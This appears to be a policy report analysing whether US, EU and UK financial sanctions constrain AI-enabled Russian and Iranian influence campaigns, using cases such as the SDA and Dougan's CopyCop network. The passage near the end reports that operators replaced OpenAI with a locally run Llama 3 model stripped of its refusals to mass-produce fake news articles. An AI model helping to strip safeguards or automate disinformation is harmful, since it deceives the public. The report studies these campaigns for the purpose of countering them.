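# Can Targeted Financial Sanctions Constrain AI-Enabled Influence Campaigns?

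## How financial sanctions work, and whom they are used against

A targeted financial sanction cuts a named person or organisation off from the money and property that a government can reach. It is usually an asset freeze, which bars anyone under the government's jurisdiction from dealing with the target's property and, in most regimes, from giving the target funds or anything else of economic value. Adding a name to the sanctions list is called a listing (US officials say "designation"). The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the British Treasury office that administers these measures, lists four aims in its *UK financial sanctions general guidance*. Three bear on influence campaigns: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by denying it resources, and to signal disapproval. The fourth is to protect the value of assets misappropriated from a country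 until they can be returned.

The United States, the European Union and Britain now use targeted financial sanctions against influence campaigns, which are coordinated, deceptive efforts by or for a foreign state to sway a public. The EU calls this activity foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). A campaign is AI-enabled when its operators use generative AI to write, translate, illustrate, voice or distribute their material. Many of these operators work from Russia or Iran and may own nothing in the West, so it is unclear what they lose from an asset freeze.

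### The parts of a campaign

A campaign starts with a client, normally a state body, that sets the aims and pays a contractor to carry them out. The contractor employs people to produce content (articles, forged documents, cartoons and videos). They publish it on websites, some copied from real newspapers and others made up, and promote it through social media accounts under false names. Amplifiers, who are people with a real following, spread it further.

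The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm, was the Russian presidential administration's contractor for Doppelganger, a campaign that cloned news sites. Martin (2026) reported in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that the EU alleges the SDA's major operations need approval from Sergey Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. The UK Government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* named SDA writers, translators and video makers, and the EU added caricaturists, monitors and a system administrator. The EU also accuses Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT, of amplifying the output of another Russian network, Storm-1516.

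A sanctions list names people and organisations, so it can include the client, the contractor, its employees, its hosting company and a known amplifier. Deepfakes and bot accounts don't qualify because they own nothing and sign no contracts. Websites are a borderline case. In May 2026 Britain listed two news sites, Euroview and Govorit, under their own names, according to the UK Government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*.

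### One listing, step by step

The US listing of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow "think tank" founded by the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin, is a useful example because AI is central to it. The U.S. Treasury set out its case against the CGE in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the press release that announced the listing after the 2024 election.

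According to the Treasury, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed the CGE's head, Valery Korovin, and his staff to run operations against the 2024 U.S. presidential election. They used generative AI to produce false stories quickly and spread them over at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another. The CGE built its own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked the work. GRU money paid for the server, the websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server, and some of it went to facilitators based in the United States. The Treasury attached no documents to these conclusions and did not have to prove them in court before imposing sanctions.

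Officials then need a legal power that fits the facts. Here the main one was *Executive Order 13848*, which President Trump signed in September 2018. It lets the Treasury, after consulting three other departments, block the property of any foreign person complicit in foreign interference in a US election. "Interference" means covert, fraudulent, deceptive or unlawful action by a foreign government or its agents to influence the vote or undermine confidence in it. The test does not require the use of AI, which serves only as evidence. The Treasury also listed the CGE under two other executive orders and a 2017 statute, on the ground that it acted for the GRU, which was already under sanctions. To get off the list, the CGE would have to defeat all of these grounds.

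The order gives the intelligence agencies 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments another 45 to report on its effects. The Treasury must then impose appropriate sanctions, but it can also act sooner. On 27 September 2024, weeks before the vote, it used the order against a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guard who had compromised the accounts of campaign officials.

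The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds a target's name to its public list without warning. The president reasoned in the order that a target with notice could move its money instantly. OFAC also publishes details that help others recognise the target. Comparable EU entries may give a person's aliases, date of birth and passport number, or a company's registration number and place of business. Web domains are not among the details the EU names, although entries may include others. A hosting firm that knows a customer by an email address and a domain may therefore have little to check against an entry.

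Banks and other firms check customers and payments against the lists, usually with software. OFSI distinguishes a name match from a target match. A 15-year-old born in Britain who shares a name with a listed Syrian general is a name match, and the firm can carry on. A customer with nearly the right name and a similar date of birth but a different address might be the listed person under a new alias, and the firm should contact OFSI at once. Britain's financial regulator reviewed more than 150 firms and found that screening failures and poor handling of alerts were the most common causes of suspected breaches, according to Mondaq's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

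A firm that finds a true match must freeze the property it holds and report it, though the target still owns that property. The freeze on the CGE covers anything it has in the United States or in the hands of a US person, but the Treasury gave no figure for the amount. The ban on services probably matters more. After the listing, the facilitators in the United States could no longer lawfully work for the CGE or take its money, although the GRU in Moscow could keep paying for the server.

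Those who deal with a target despite the sanctions can also be penalised. The Treasury warns that banks and others may face enforcement action or be sanctioned themselves. In Britain a breach carries up to seven years in prison, a monetary penalty or both, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for importers and exporters*. A criminal conviction requires that the offender knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, whose funds they were handling. Fines have no such requirement, and the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* describes them as available on a "strict liability" basis. Brohi and Drury's *New enforcement powers for Office of Financial Sanctions (OFSI) Implementation* reports that OFSI intends to double the maximum fine to £2 million. In the EU each member state sets its own penalties. A firm there is not liable if it had no reason to suspect a breach, but it loses that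 defence if it skipped simple checks.

Governments can also grant exceptions for expenses such as food, rent and legal fees, and can take a name off the list. The EU must review its list at least once a year.

### Three legal regimes

The US order protects federal elections against interference by any foreign government. The EU regime concerns only Russia but covers a wider range of conduct, from sabotage to the obstruction of elections. It consists of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) and a directly binding companion, *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024). The Regulation of October 2024 required information manipulation to be "coordinated". By May 2025 the corresponding clause of the Decision no longer contained that word, so the Council, where the member states' governments sit, has less to prove when it imposes sanctions.

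Britain sanctions influence contractors under *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (UK Government, 2019), whose main purpose is to make Russia stop destabilising Ukraine. Ministers therefore describe a contractor as undermining support for Ukraine, even when its audience is French or German. They can also list any "Government of Russia-affiliated entity", which includes any organisation that receives a financial or other material benefit from the Russian state. This lets them sanction a contractor the Kremlin pays without proving that it deceived anyone.

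| | US: Executive Order 13848 | EU: Decision 2024/2643 and Regulation 2024/2642 | UK: Russia Regulations 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for listing | The Treasury determines that a foreign person was complicit in interference in a federal election, materially assisted it, or belongs to or acts for a listed party | The member states agree unanimously that a person is responsible for, supports, benefits from or facilitates destabilising acts attributable to the Russian government, including information manipulation | A minister has reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in destabilising Ukraine, or in supporting or benefiting from the Russian government |
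| Reach over foreign firms | Binds US persons and anyone in the US; foreign firms may not cause a US person to commit a breach | Binds EU nationals and EU companies everywhere, and foreign firms for business done at least partly in the EU | Binds UK persons everywhere and anyone acting in the UK; other foreign firms need a connection to the UK |
| Companies that a listed person owns or controls | The freeze extends to companies in which listed persons together own 50% or more; control without ownership is a ground for a separate listing | The freeze covers assets that a listed person owns, holds or controls; the text has no percentage | The freeze extends to companies in which the person holds more than 50%, can appoint most of the board, or can in practice get their way |

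The British minister can also use an urgent procedure to list someone already under similar US, EU, Australian or Canadian sanctions. The listing can last 56 days, and another 56 after a fresh certification, before the minister has to meet the usual test.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *OFAC and OFSI Publish Joint Guidance Comparing US and UK Sanctions Regimes* contrasts the broad reach of US law, which includes secondary sanctions on foreigners who deal with a target, with British law, which applies based on territory and nationality. A hosting company in a third country may therefore break no British law by serving a listed contractor. But it could still be listed itself, because the US, UK and EU can all list those who supply or support a target. The EU can also ban all transactions with foreign banks, crypto firms and providers of technical help that it names in a separate annex.

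US and British ownership rules can treat the same company differently. Suppose two listed Russians each hold 30% of a web publisher. US law adds the stakes together and blocks the publisher because the total is 60%. British law normally does not add them, so the publisher is not frozen unless the two act jointly or one of them controls it. Steptoe's *OFAC and OFSI Publish First Joint Sanctions Compliance Guide* also notes this difference in how stakes are counted. If a listed person owns no shares but gives orders to a friend who owns them all, the British freeze applies at once, because the UK Government's Regulations cover companies whose affairs would in practice follow the listed person's wishes. The US freeze does not apply until OFAC lists the company or the friend.

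The British rule looks better suited to operators who hide behind front men, but it leaves each bank or hosting firm to work out who is really in charge. Companies have told the government that this is hard, and in February 2026 OFSI asked industry for evidence on the problem in its *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026). A company cannot lift a freeze under either system just by changing its name, but a new name makes it harder to find.

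### Four measures that are not financial sanctions

News reports often run sanctions together with other actions against the same campaign.

A broadcasting ban stops the distribution of an outlet's content. The EU Decision prohibits operators from carrying, or helping to carry, anything from the outlets listed in one annex, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider or video platform. The asset freeze has a separate annex, and an outlet can be listed in one and not the other. The ban also raises free-speech objections more directly than the freeze does, because it restricts the content itself.

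In a platform takedown, a company such as Meta removes accounts, pages or adverts from its own service under its own rules. The company can act without a government list, and the takedown does not close the operator's bank account. In a domain seizure, the authorities take control of a web address. In 2024, the US Justice Department seized domains that it linked to the SDA, but the SDA could still register others.

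An indictment charges a particular person with a crime. Prosecutors must prove the charge at trial, and it usually achieves little until police in some country arrest the accused. A sanctions listing requires neither an arrest nor a trial. In September 2026, US prosecutors unveiled charges against an alleged member of the pro-Russian hacker group NoName057(16), and in November the EU added the group itself to its cyber sanctions list.

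### Who is on the lists

Most listings for influence work concern Russia and Iran. Britain listed 40 people and organisations for Russian information warfare between October 2024 and the spring of 2026, then 56 more on a single day in May. On 16 November 2026 the EU added 30 people and one organisation, the SDA, to its destabilisation list, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026). Of the 30 people, 24 worked for the SDA. Britain had already listed 22 of them, so different governments' totals include many of the same people.

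These are the operators that matter most for judging what sanctions do:

- The SDA and its partner company Structura produced Doppelganger; the SDA has been under EU sanctions since 2023.
- ANO Dialog takes its tasks from the presidential administration and runs both open and covert online outlets.
- Storm-1516 is a network that spreads staged videos and false stories through invented news sites, and Britain says that the CGE coordinated support for it.
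- Rybar is a Telegram channel and media company with affiliates in 28 languages, whose staff use AI-driven content to react quickly to events.
- Pravfond is a foundation nominally for Russians abroad; Estonian intelligence considers it a GRU front, and leaked reports suggest that it funded the news sites Euromore and Golos.
- African Initiative employs Russian intelligence officers and runs information operations in West Africa.
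- AEZA Group is a hosting company, and Britain listed it for serving the SDA's campaigns.
- The Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, planned operations to inflame tensions among American voters before the 2024 election.
- Emennet Pasargad is an Iranian cybersecurity firm that OFAC listed in November 2021 for attempting to influence the 2020 US election.

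It is less clear whether sanctions for influence work also target China. AJ Bell's *Britain sanctions Russian, Chinese entities over disinfo, cyber threat* reported that Britain listed two Chinese companies for alleged cyber activities against the UK and its allies, and that only the Russian targets listed that day were sanctioned for influence work. The headline of ClickOrlando's *UK sanctions Russian and Chinese firms suspected of being malign actors* (2025) nonetheless groups the two countries' companies under the theme of information warfare. This one British action doesn't show whether the US and EU lists include Chinese targets for influence work. The law explains part of the imbalance between Russian and Chinese targets. The EU's destabilisation regime and Britain's Russia Regulations could apply to a Chinese contractor only if it had some tie to Russia or to the war in Ukraine, whereas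 the US order would apply to one that covertly interfered in a federal election on Beijing's behalf.

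## What it would mean for sanctions to constrain a campaign

Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), of the research group EU DisinfoLab, reported that Doppelganger was still running in May 2024, ten months after the EU listed the SDA. If the EU wanted to stop the campaign, it had failed by then. But it may have wanted to make the campaign more expensive or to put its disapproval on record, and Doppelganger's survival is little evidence of whether it achieved either.

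### Three aims, judged separately

Scholars also use OFSI's three aims, to coerce, constrain and signal. The political scientist Francesco Giumelli, in evidence to the British government, described constraint as weakening a target because the sender dislikes what the target is about to do. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, describe constraint more practically, as raising the cost of the target's activities or forcing it into expensive changes of strategy and supply. They judge each aim separately, since a sanction that fails to change a target's mind may still drain its resources.

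Coercion works only if the target chooses to change its conduct and believes that doing so would end the sanctions. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, 2023), a study of sanctions on organised crime, gives some reason to doubt that targets would believe this. It cites a 2021 Treasury review that counted roughly 12,000 US listings and nearly 3,000 removals over two decades, and a US diplomat interviewed for the study described the removal process as opaque.

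Influence campaigns add a difficulty because the contractor works for money while the client has political motives. Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider strongly ideological targets almost impossible to coerce and think constraint is a better aim for them. A contractor might give in to get delisted. Badica, a diamond-buying house in the Central African Republic, got off the UN list after six years, reportedly by promising audits and a due diligence policy. But if the SDA gave up its work, the Russian presidential administration could hire someone else.

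Sanctions can constrain a target that doesn't agree with them, for example by causing a contractor to lose its servers. The signal they send can also affect people other than the target. Some financiers of terrorism on the UN list felt no shame, because they thought their cause was just, but their neighbours shunned them.

Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo also distinguish the effect on a listed party from the effect on the network around it. A listing could ruin the SDA without reducing Russian influence work if the Kremlin moved its funding to ANO Dialog. To constrain a campaign, sanctions have to weaken the whole operation, including the parts that no government has listed.

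### What the UN record shows

Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016), in *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions*, describe a conventional view that governments impose sanctions to force a change in behaviour and that sanctions seldom work. Their project, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, brought together more than 50 scholars and officials to score every targeted sanction the UN imposed between 1991 and 2013 on all three aims. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (2018) describes how the researchers divided 23 country regimes into 63 episodes to track changes in the targets and in what the Security Council wanted.

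In its codebook, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) gave each episode two scores for each aim, one of which rated the outcome from 1 to 5. For constraint, a 1 meant the target felt no discernible effect. A 2 meant it could manage the extra cost, which made the sanctions "largely a nuisance factor". A 3 meant slightly higher costs, perhaps with some delay or less frequent activity. A 4 or 5 meant costs rose further and the target changed its strategy.

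The other score, from 0 to 5, measured how much the UN sanctions had contributed to the outcome, as opposed to diplomacy, force or other governments' sanctions. An episode counted as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. It counted as mixed if the outcome scored 3 and the contribution at least 3, and as ineffective otherwise. A contribution score of 3 meant only that sanctions had reinforced other measures, so an episode could count as effective even if the sanctions had done no more than that.

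Biersteker and Hudáková (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, reported the results:

| Rating | Attempts to coerce | Attempts to constrain | Attempts to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

(Another table in the paper gives 25% for effective signalling.) Across all three aims, the researchers rated 38 of 175 attempts (22%) effective. They warn that this average overstates how well sanctions work, because it gives signalling the same weight as changing behaviour, which is much harder.

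The 27% in the table comes from UN episodes that mostly differ from the SDA's case, so it is not an estimate of the chance that sanctions would constrain the SDA. Nearly 60% of the episodes were mainly about armed conflict, mostly in Africa. The Security Council embargoed the weapons that rebel groups bought and the diamonds or timber that they sold. It also never relied on sanctions alone. Diplomacy accompanied them in 97% of episodes and military force in 55%. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that a single type of sanction, such as a travel ban, was never effective on its own.

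The terrorism cases look closer to influence work, and the UN did much better in them, constraining its targets in two-thirds of episodes. After 2001, Al-Qaeda lost almost all ability to move money across borders through formal financial institutions. But UN sanctions bind every state, and no great power was funding Al-Qaeda. Russia can veto any UN measure against its contractors and can pay them through its own banks.

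Older research on sanctions against whole economies gives a more useful hint. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions succeeded in about a third of cases overall, but in almost half of those where trade with the sender had exceeded 10% of the target's GDP. About 40% of the successes in changing behaviour came in the first year, while some 60% of the failures had lasted more than three years, long enough for the target to adjust. Though a contractor differs from an economy, it too has less to lose if it buys little from the West, and more time to adapt the longer it stays listed. The consortium's researchers completed their data in 2013, according to the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*, so the data contain no evidence on how AI changes this.

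The scoring method does carry over. It assesses how much worse off the target is separately from how much of that is due to sanctions.

### Deterring a campaign and degrading it

Deterrence means that someone refrains from acting because they expect to lose more than they would gain. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in July 2026, distinguishes several forms of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, so that it no longer seems worth trying. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty for attempting an attack.

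Degrading a campaign differs from denial and punishment because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If a hosting company cancels a contractor's servers and its sites go offline for a week, the campaign is weaker for that week. Denial has worked if the client sees this happen repeatedly and stops paying for websites, and punishment has worked if a translator turns down the job for fear of ending up on a sanctions list.

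Colley classes sanctions as deterrence by punishment. That fits the translator's case, but it leaves out the ban on supplying a listed party, which can degrade a campaign even when its operators do not fear punishment.

### A contractor that publishes as much as before

Suppose a contractor publishes 1,000 articles a month, spends €100,000 and reaches a million people. After it is sanctioned, it still publishes 1,000 articles. But it now rents servers through a middleman and keeps replacing cancelled domains, so it spends €150,000 and reaches only 600,000 people. The cost of reaching one person has risen from 10 cents to 25.

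Counting articles would show no change in this example. A report for CREST, a British centre for security research, more usefully distinguishes the effort that goes into a campaign, the audience's exposure to it, and its effect on that audience. Here, effort has risen and exposure has fallen, but the effect on readers' beliefs is unknown.

On the UN researchers' scale, the contractor could score anywhere from 2 to 4. If the client pays the extra €50,000 without complaint, the listing is a nuisance. If the contractor has to close its German-language operation to find the money, it has changed its strategy and scores a 4. However, the scale measures costs and activity and doesn't separately count lost readers. This is a serious gap for an influence campaign, because the client is paying for an audience. Losing 400,000 readers probably hurts the campaign more than an extra €50,000 that a state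 can easily cover.

The contractor is therefore constrained, although it has not stopped or changed its mind. But the listing may not be responsible. If a platform removed the contractor's adverts under its own rules, and would have done so without the listing, then the platform caused the loss of readers. AI can also hide the listing's effect. The contractor might save €50,000 by replacing writers with a model, which could restore its old budget, but the listing would still have cost it money that it could have spent on advertising.

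### Four conditions

The argument that sanctions constrain influence campaigns depends on four conditions:

1. The campaign needs things that firms within reach of the law sell, such as hosting, domains, advertising or payment services.
2. The campaign cannot return quickly under another name.
3. Suppliers and platforms act on the listing: they recognise the customer and cut it off.
4. People who might take part fear a listing enough to stay away or to ask for more money.

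The conditions about supplies, names and enforcement must all hold for sanctions to constrain a campaign. If a contractor buys everything in Russia, a Dutch hosting firm's customer checks won't affect it, however careful they are. If the Dutch firm does cut the contractor off, but the contractor can open a new account the next morning, the cutoff delays it by only a day.

Fear of being listed can constrain a campaign even when sanctions have no other effect on it. A freelance video maker who has a bank account in Berlin, or who hopes to work abroad one day, may refuse the job even though the contractor's servers are safe in Moscow. Former US officials told Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo something similar about Mexican drug trafficking. They thought sanctions were unlikely to influence leaders like El Chapo but more likely to influence people further down. One former ambassador singled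 out the third or fourth level of money launderers, who live in gated communities and are rarely sanctioned.

Even if sanctions lead people to leave a campaign, they may move to work that is just as harmful. A Libyan trafficker whom the UN listed in 2018 gave up his direct part in human smuggling and reportedly moved into the drug trade, which paid better. An employee who quits a listed influence contractor could likewise join one that no government has noticed yet.

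### What would count as evidence

Time offline, the hours or weeks an operator takes to replace a cancelled server or domain with a working one, is the easiest thing to measure. A gap of a few hours would suggest that the operator had a spare ready, but it could still matter a great deal just before an election.

The cost of rebuilding is harder to find because operators don't publish their invoices, budgets or staff hours, though these sometimes appear in leaks and court files. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo suggest looking for reduced access to banks and more "friction" in payments, such as middlemen's fees. A work-around is then evidence of some cost as well as evasion.

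The audience recovered is the share of former readers who find the replacement site. Any figure for it needs a date, since an outlet may recover a tenth of its readers in a week and most of them in a year. The people lost are those who resign or turn down work. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo also list trouble recruiting key support staff among their signs of constraint.

Counts of posts, articles or web addresses are much easier to obtain but much less informative. Miguel and colleagues concluded that sanctions and takedowns had caused "slowdowns rather than shutdowns" in Doppelganger's production, yet they also saw more web addresses and adverts than before. That increase might mean that the campaign was growing, or equally that its addresses were being lost faster and the operators needed more of them to maintain the same level of activity. Colley cites forensic research which found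 that many of Doppelganger's cloned sites were basic and unfinished, possibly because their makers expected to lose them. When AI can fill such a site at very little cost, the number of sites is an even poorer measure of how much the operator has invested or lost.

The CREST report calls reach and engagement numbers "likely misleading" as a guide to influence, partly because it is unclear how much automated accounts inflate them. It concludes that Britain has no adequate method for estimating what foreign state campaigns do to the public, so officials could overestimate or underestimate the effect. Some effects may also build up over years of repeated targeting, and comparing the month before a listing with the month after would miss them.

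### What would have happened without the listing

Even with better measurements, judging sanctions would require comparing them with the alternatives. In Giumelli's view, sanctions have failed only if another course of action would have done better. Giumelli and Ivan (2013), in *The effectiveness of EU sanctions*, also count the costs to the side imposing them. A listing that achieves little may therefore be the right choice if the alternative was to do nothing, but a poor one if the same investigators could have spent their time getting domains cancelled.

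The effect of a listing is hard to measure because nobody can observe the campaign that would have run without it. Governments tend to act in the same months as platforms, registrars and prosecutors, and often because a campaign has just become prominent, when its output might have fallen anyway. Approaching elections increase output, as does cheaper AI, which could make the number of articles rise even if sanctions are constraining the campaign.

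One partial remedy is to compare a listed contractor with an unlisted one that works for the same client. But if the client moves work from the listed firm to the unlisted one, the comparison exaggerates the effect, because one firm shrinks and the other grows while the campaign stays the same size. Another partial remedy is to use the gap between listings. The EU listed the SDA in July 2023 and the United States did so in March 2024, so if a payment channel closed only after March 2024, the American listing is the more likely cause. Suppliers' records would be better than either method, since they can show who closed an account, when and why.

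Deterrence is the hardest effect to establish because a campaign that never took place leaves no web addresses to count. And, as Colley points out, researchers cannot prove why someone chose not to act unless that person tells them.

### The StratCom COE review

Colley's review is the broadest recent summary of this evidence. It covers English-language reports and articles published since 2016, on measures ranging from media literacy to cyber operations. Colley found good evidence for fact-checking and media literacy, which researchers can test on volunteers, but very little on measures that target the operators, such as sanctions, which researchers cannot assign at random.

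Colley concludes that growing evidence shows sanctions impose significant short-term costs, which cause operators to reorganise, often less efficiently. Sanctions may also deter individuals and organisations from taking part. But a well-resourced state can probably find alternatives, and Colley thinks sanctions are less likely to deter it in the longer term. No single measure can be expected to raise costs enough to deter a sponsor, so any deterrent effect would have to come from several measures combined. Persuading sponsors to pick other targets is a more realistic hope than ending their campaigns, but it would not help the countries they target instead. These doubts carry some weight because Colley favours disrupting hostile operators and argues that governments should not reject such measures on principle.

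The favourable part of the verdict needs more caution. Colley counts broadcasting bans as sanctions, and the review's clearest evidence of short-term effects comes from the EU's ban on RT, after which the outlet's web traffic fell. An asset freeze doesn't block a website, so it can reduce an audience only if a supplier or platform acts on it. But in the review's main example, the SDA could still use businesses in several EU countries in 2026, years after it was listed.

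## What a campaign has to pay for, and what AI makes cheaper

In 2025 John Mark Dougan complained that he had a budget of only about $3,000 a month. Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016, works for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank that the United States sanctioned on 31 December 2024. The complaint appears in messages that hackers took from his computers and published in November 2026, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German summary of the investigative outlet CORRECTIV's reporting on the leak. The American security company Recorded Future calls Dougan's network CopyCop and equates it with Storm-1516. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes at least 300 new websites to the network between January and September 2025. If Dougan's budget had paid for all 300 and nothing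 else, each would have cost about $10 a month.

An asset freeze can hurt an operation this cheap only if it has to buy something essential from sellers whom the law binds.

| Input | Who sells it | Does sanctions law bind the seller? | What AI has done to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and translators | Employees and freelancers, mostly in Russia | Only those who live in, or are citizens of, a sanctioning country | Cut it to almost nothing for routine text |
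| Video | Staff, actors, and makers of video and voice software | Western software firms and freelancers, yes; Russian ones, no | Cut it sharply for faked voices, faces and graphics |
| AI models | Commercial developers; open-weight models are free to download | Commercial developers mostly yes, but a downloaded model needs no further seller | Made a usable model free, apart from the hardware |
| Servers | Hosting companies in many countries, or the operator's own machine | Yes in the US, EU and UK; no in Russia | Changed it little |
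| Domains | Registrars, which sell addresses, and the registries behind them | Often, since an American company runs .com and a French body runs .fr | Changed it little |
| Adverts | Social media platforms and advertising networks, many of them American | Usually | Made adverts cheaper to produce, but not to place |
| Paid influencers | People with a following, often in the target country | Yes, if they live there | Changed it little |
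| Local organisers | Residents of the target country | Yes, if that country has sanctions of its own | Changed it little |

The price of text has fallen the most. AI companies charge by the token, which is about three quarters of a word. A model reads and writes roughly 2,000 tokens to rewrite an 800-word article, so at $1 per million tokens, a thousand such articles would cost about $2. Translation costs no more than rewriting, which may be why CopyCop could add sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025. Domains now cost more than the articles on them. At around $10 each per year, 300 domains would use up a month of Dougan's budget.

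People who do small jobs on the ground can also be very cheap. Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s hackers had priorities* reports that the GRU's Unit 29155 paid locals in Ukraine between $1 and $5 a task in 2021. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) describes a scheme that pays volunteers to flood websites with traffic. A volunteer whose device sends 500,000 successful requests in a day earns 50 dCoin, worth about $1.20. These are cyberattacks rather than influence campaigns, but the rate suggests what people will accept for easy work they can also see as patriotic.

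### Who paid for the CGE's websites

The leaked messages show a listed organisation's finances in unusual detail. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, explains that an anonymous source gave CORRECTIV a reconstructed copy of Dougan's desktop, with chats, emails, documents and browser data. The source said the copy was incomplete. CORRECTIV checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending an email that appears in the leak. The leak is therefore good evidence, though no court has tested it.

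Dougan began working for the CGE in 2021, when he was getting by as an IT consultant and the centre wanted someone to manage a website and video streams for a planned foundation. From 2022 a CGE employee, Yuri Khoroshevsky, sent him proof of payments. One receipt from August 2022 was for 108,000 roubles, then about €1,500, "for August and the equipment". Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that such documents arrived regularly in 2022 and 2023, and that the payments covered the running of Dougan's fake websites.

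Earlier press reports identified Khoroshevsky as a member of GRU Unit 29155, but the leak does not prove it. Dougan told CORRECTIV that he advises the CGE but has never taken money from anyone called Yuri. Faktenfackel points out that this does not rule out payments from the CGE itself or through other senders.

The 2022 receipt was in roubles, and Dougan lived in Russia and needed an account at the Russian bank Sberbank. An American sanctions listing could not interrupt a payment like that. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) adds that Dougan acted as a small cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU but received almost no money himself. There was therefore very little to freeze. In July 2022 he had to show the migration authorities that he had 165,000 roubles (just under $2,000), and a friend had sent him 70,000 of that to put in the account.

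US law bars Dougan, as an American citizen, from providing services to the CGE, even from Moscow. But he left the United States after an FBI raid, and breaking that rule matters to him only if he returns or another country hands him over. The US order on election interference covers only foreigners, so the Treasury could not have used it to list him. The EU listed him on 15 December 2025, on the ground that he received Russian support and instructions for influencing elections. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) describes him as the first American to face such EU sanctions.

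The U.S.-based facilitators were more exposed than anyone in Moscow because their homes and bank accounts were in the United States. The U.S. Treasury did not name them or say how much GRU money they received. Losing them would have hurt the CGE if they did something nobody in Moscow could do, such as renting servers with an American payment card, but it could have managed without them if they mainly gave advice.

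### From a rented model to a downloaded one

The first AI that Dougan's operation used came from an American supplier. In September 2023 DCWeekly, one of its early sites, began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles taken from other outlets. Researchers at Clemson University connected DCWeekly to a group of invented American newspapers with names like Miami Chron and Chicago Chron (Recorded Future, 2024).

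Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues used this switch to measure AI's effect on a real propaganda site in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article. They found that DCWeekly published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted the model. In a survey experiment that showed people articles from both periods, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is the most direct evidence that AI raises a campaign's output, but it comes from one site, and other things changed at about the same time. The war in Gaza began a few weeks after the switch and gave every news site more to publish. The survey also tested the effect of reading an article, not whether anyone would have come across it.

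The CGE had moved from OpenAI to its own AI server before the Treasury listed it. The Washington Post reported on the server in October 2024, two months before the listing, so the listing could not have prompted the move. The CGE had moved as a precaution against suppliers. If it had still been using OpenAI, the listing would have legally required the American company to cut it off.

Recorded Future pieced together which AI model the operators ran on their own machines. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan spoke of using an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and of asking the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train it on. Footage from a French television interview that June showed a script on his screen that called Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. An article on one CopyCop site, Bayou City News, still contained a line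 of model output that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The closest match was the smallest model in the Llama 3 family, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Recorded Future named two modified versions of it that CopyCop was probably using.

Meta trains its models to refuse some requests, but other people publish copies with much of that training undone. A model this size can run on a single good gaming computer. An operator who runs it that way has no account for a company to close, and neither a sanctions listing nor an AI developer's ban removes a file the operator has already copied.

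Using local models with their refusals removed has lowered the quality of CopyCop's output, because removing refusals can also make a model worse at following instructions. CopyCop's software prompts the model for each article in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read, so the article can go onto a website without anyone handling it. Sometimes the model replied with a comment on the task instead, and the site published that. One supposed exclusive about Russian plans to retaliate against Ukraine ended with a note that "the tone is objective and factual". Readers can see from such mistakes that an article is machine-written, and researchers can use them to connect the sites to each other. For this reason, Recorded Future thinks that using local models probably constrains the network.

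This constraint is weak and probably temporary. An editor could remove the stray sentences in seconds, and Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the operators can replace it with a better model at any time. Dougan himself complained about bias. He said there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and wanted to train one from the Russian perspective, which would take far more money and computing power than he had.

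### The network after the listings

On 29 January 2025, 29 days after the US listed the CGE, CopyCop's operators registered 35 domains for sites aimed at Americans. Recorded Future traced them, with near certainty, to a single internet address belonging to Linode, a hosting service owned by the American company Akamai. Most also used Cloudflare, another American company, whose service hides where a site is hosted. US law bars both companies from serving the CGE.

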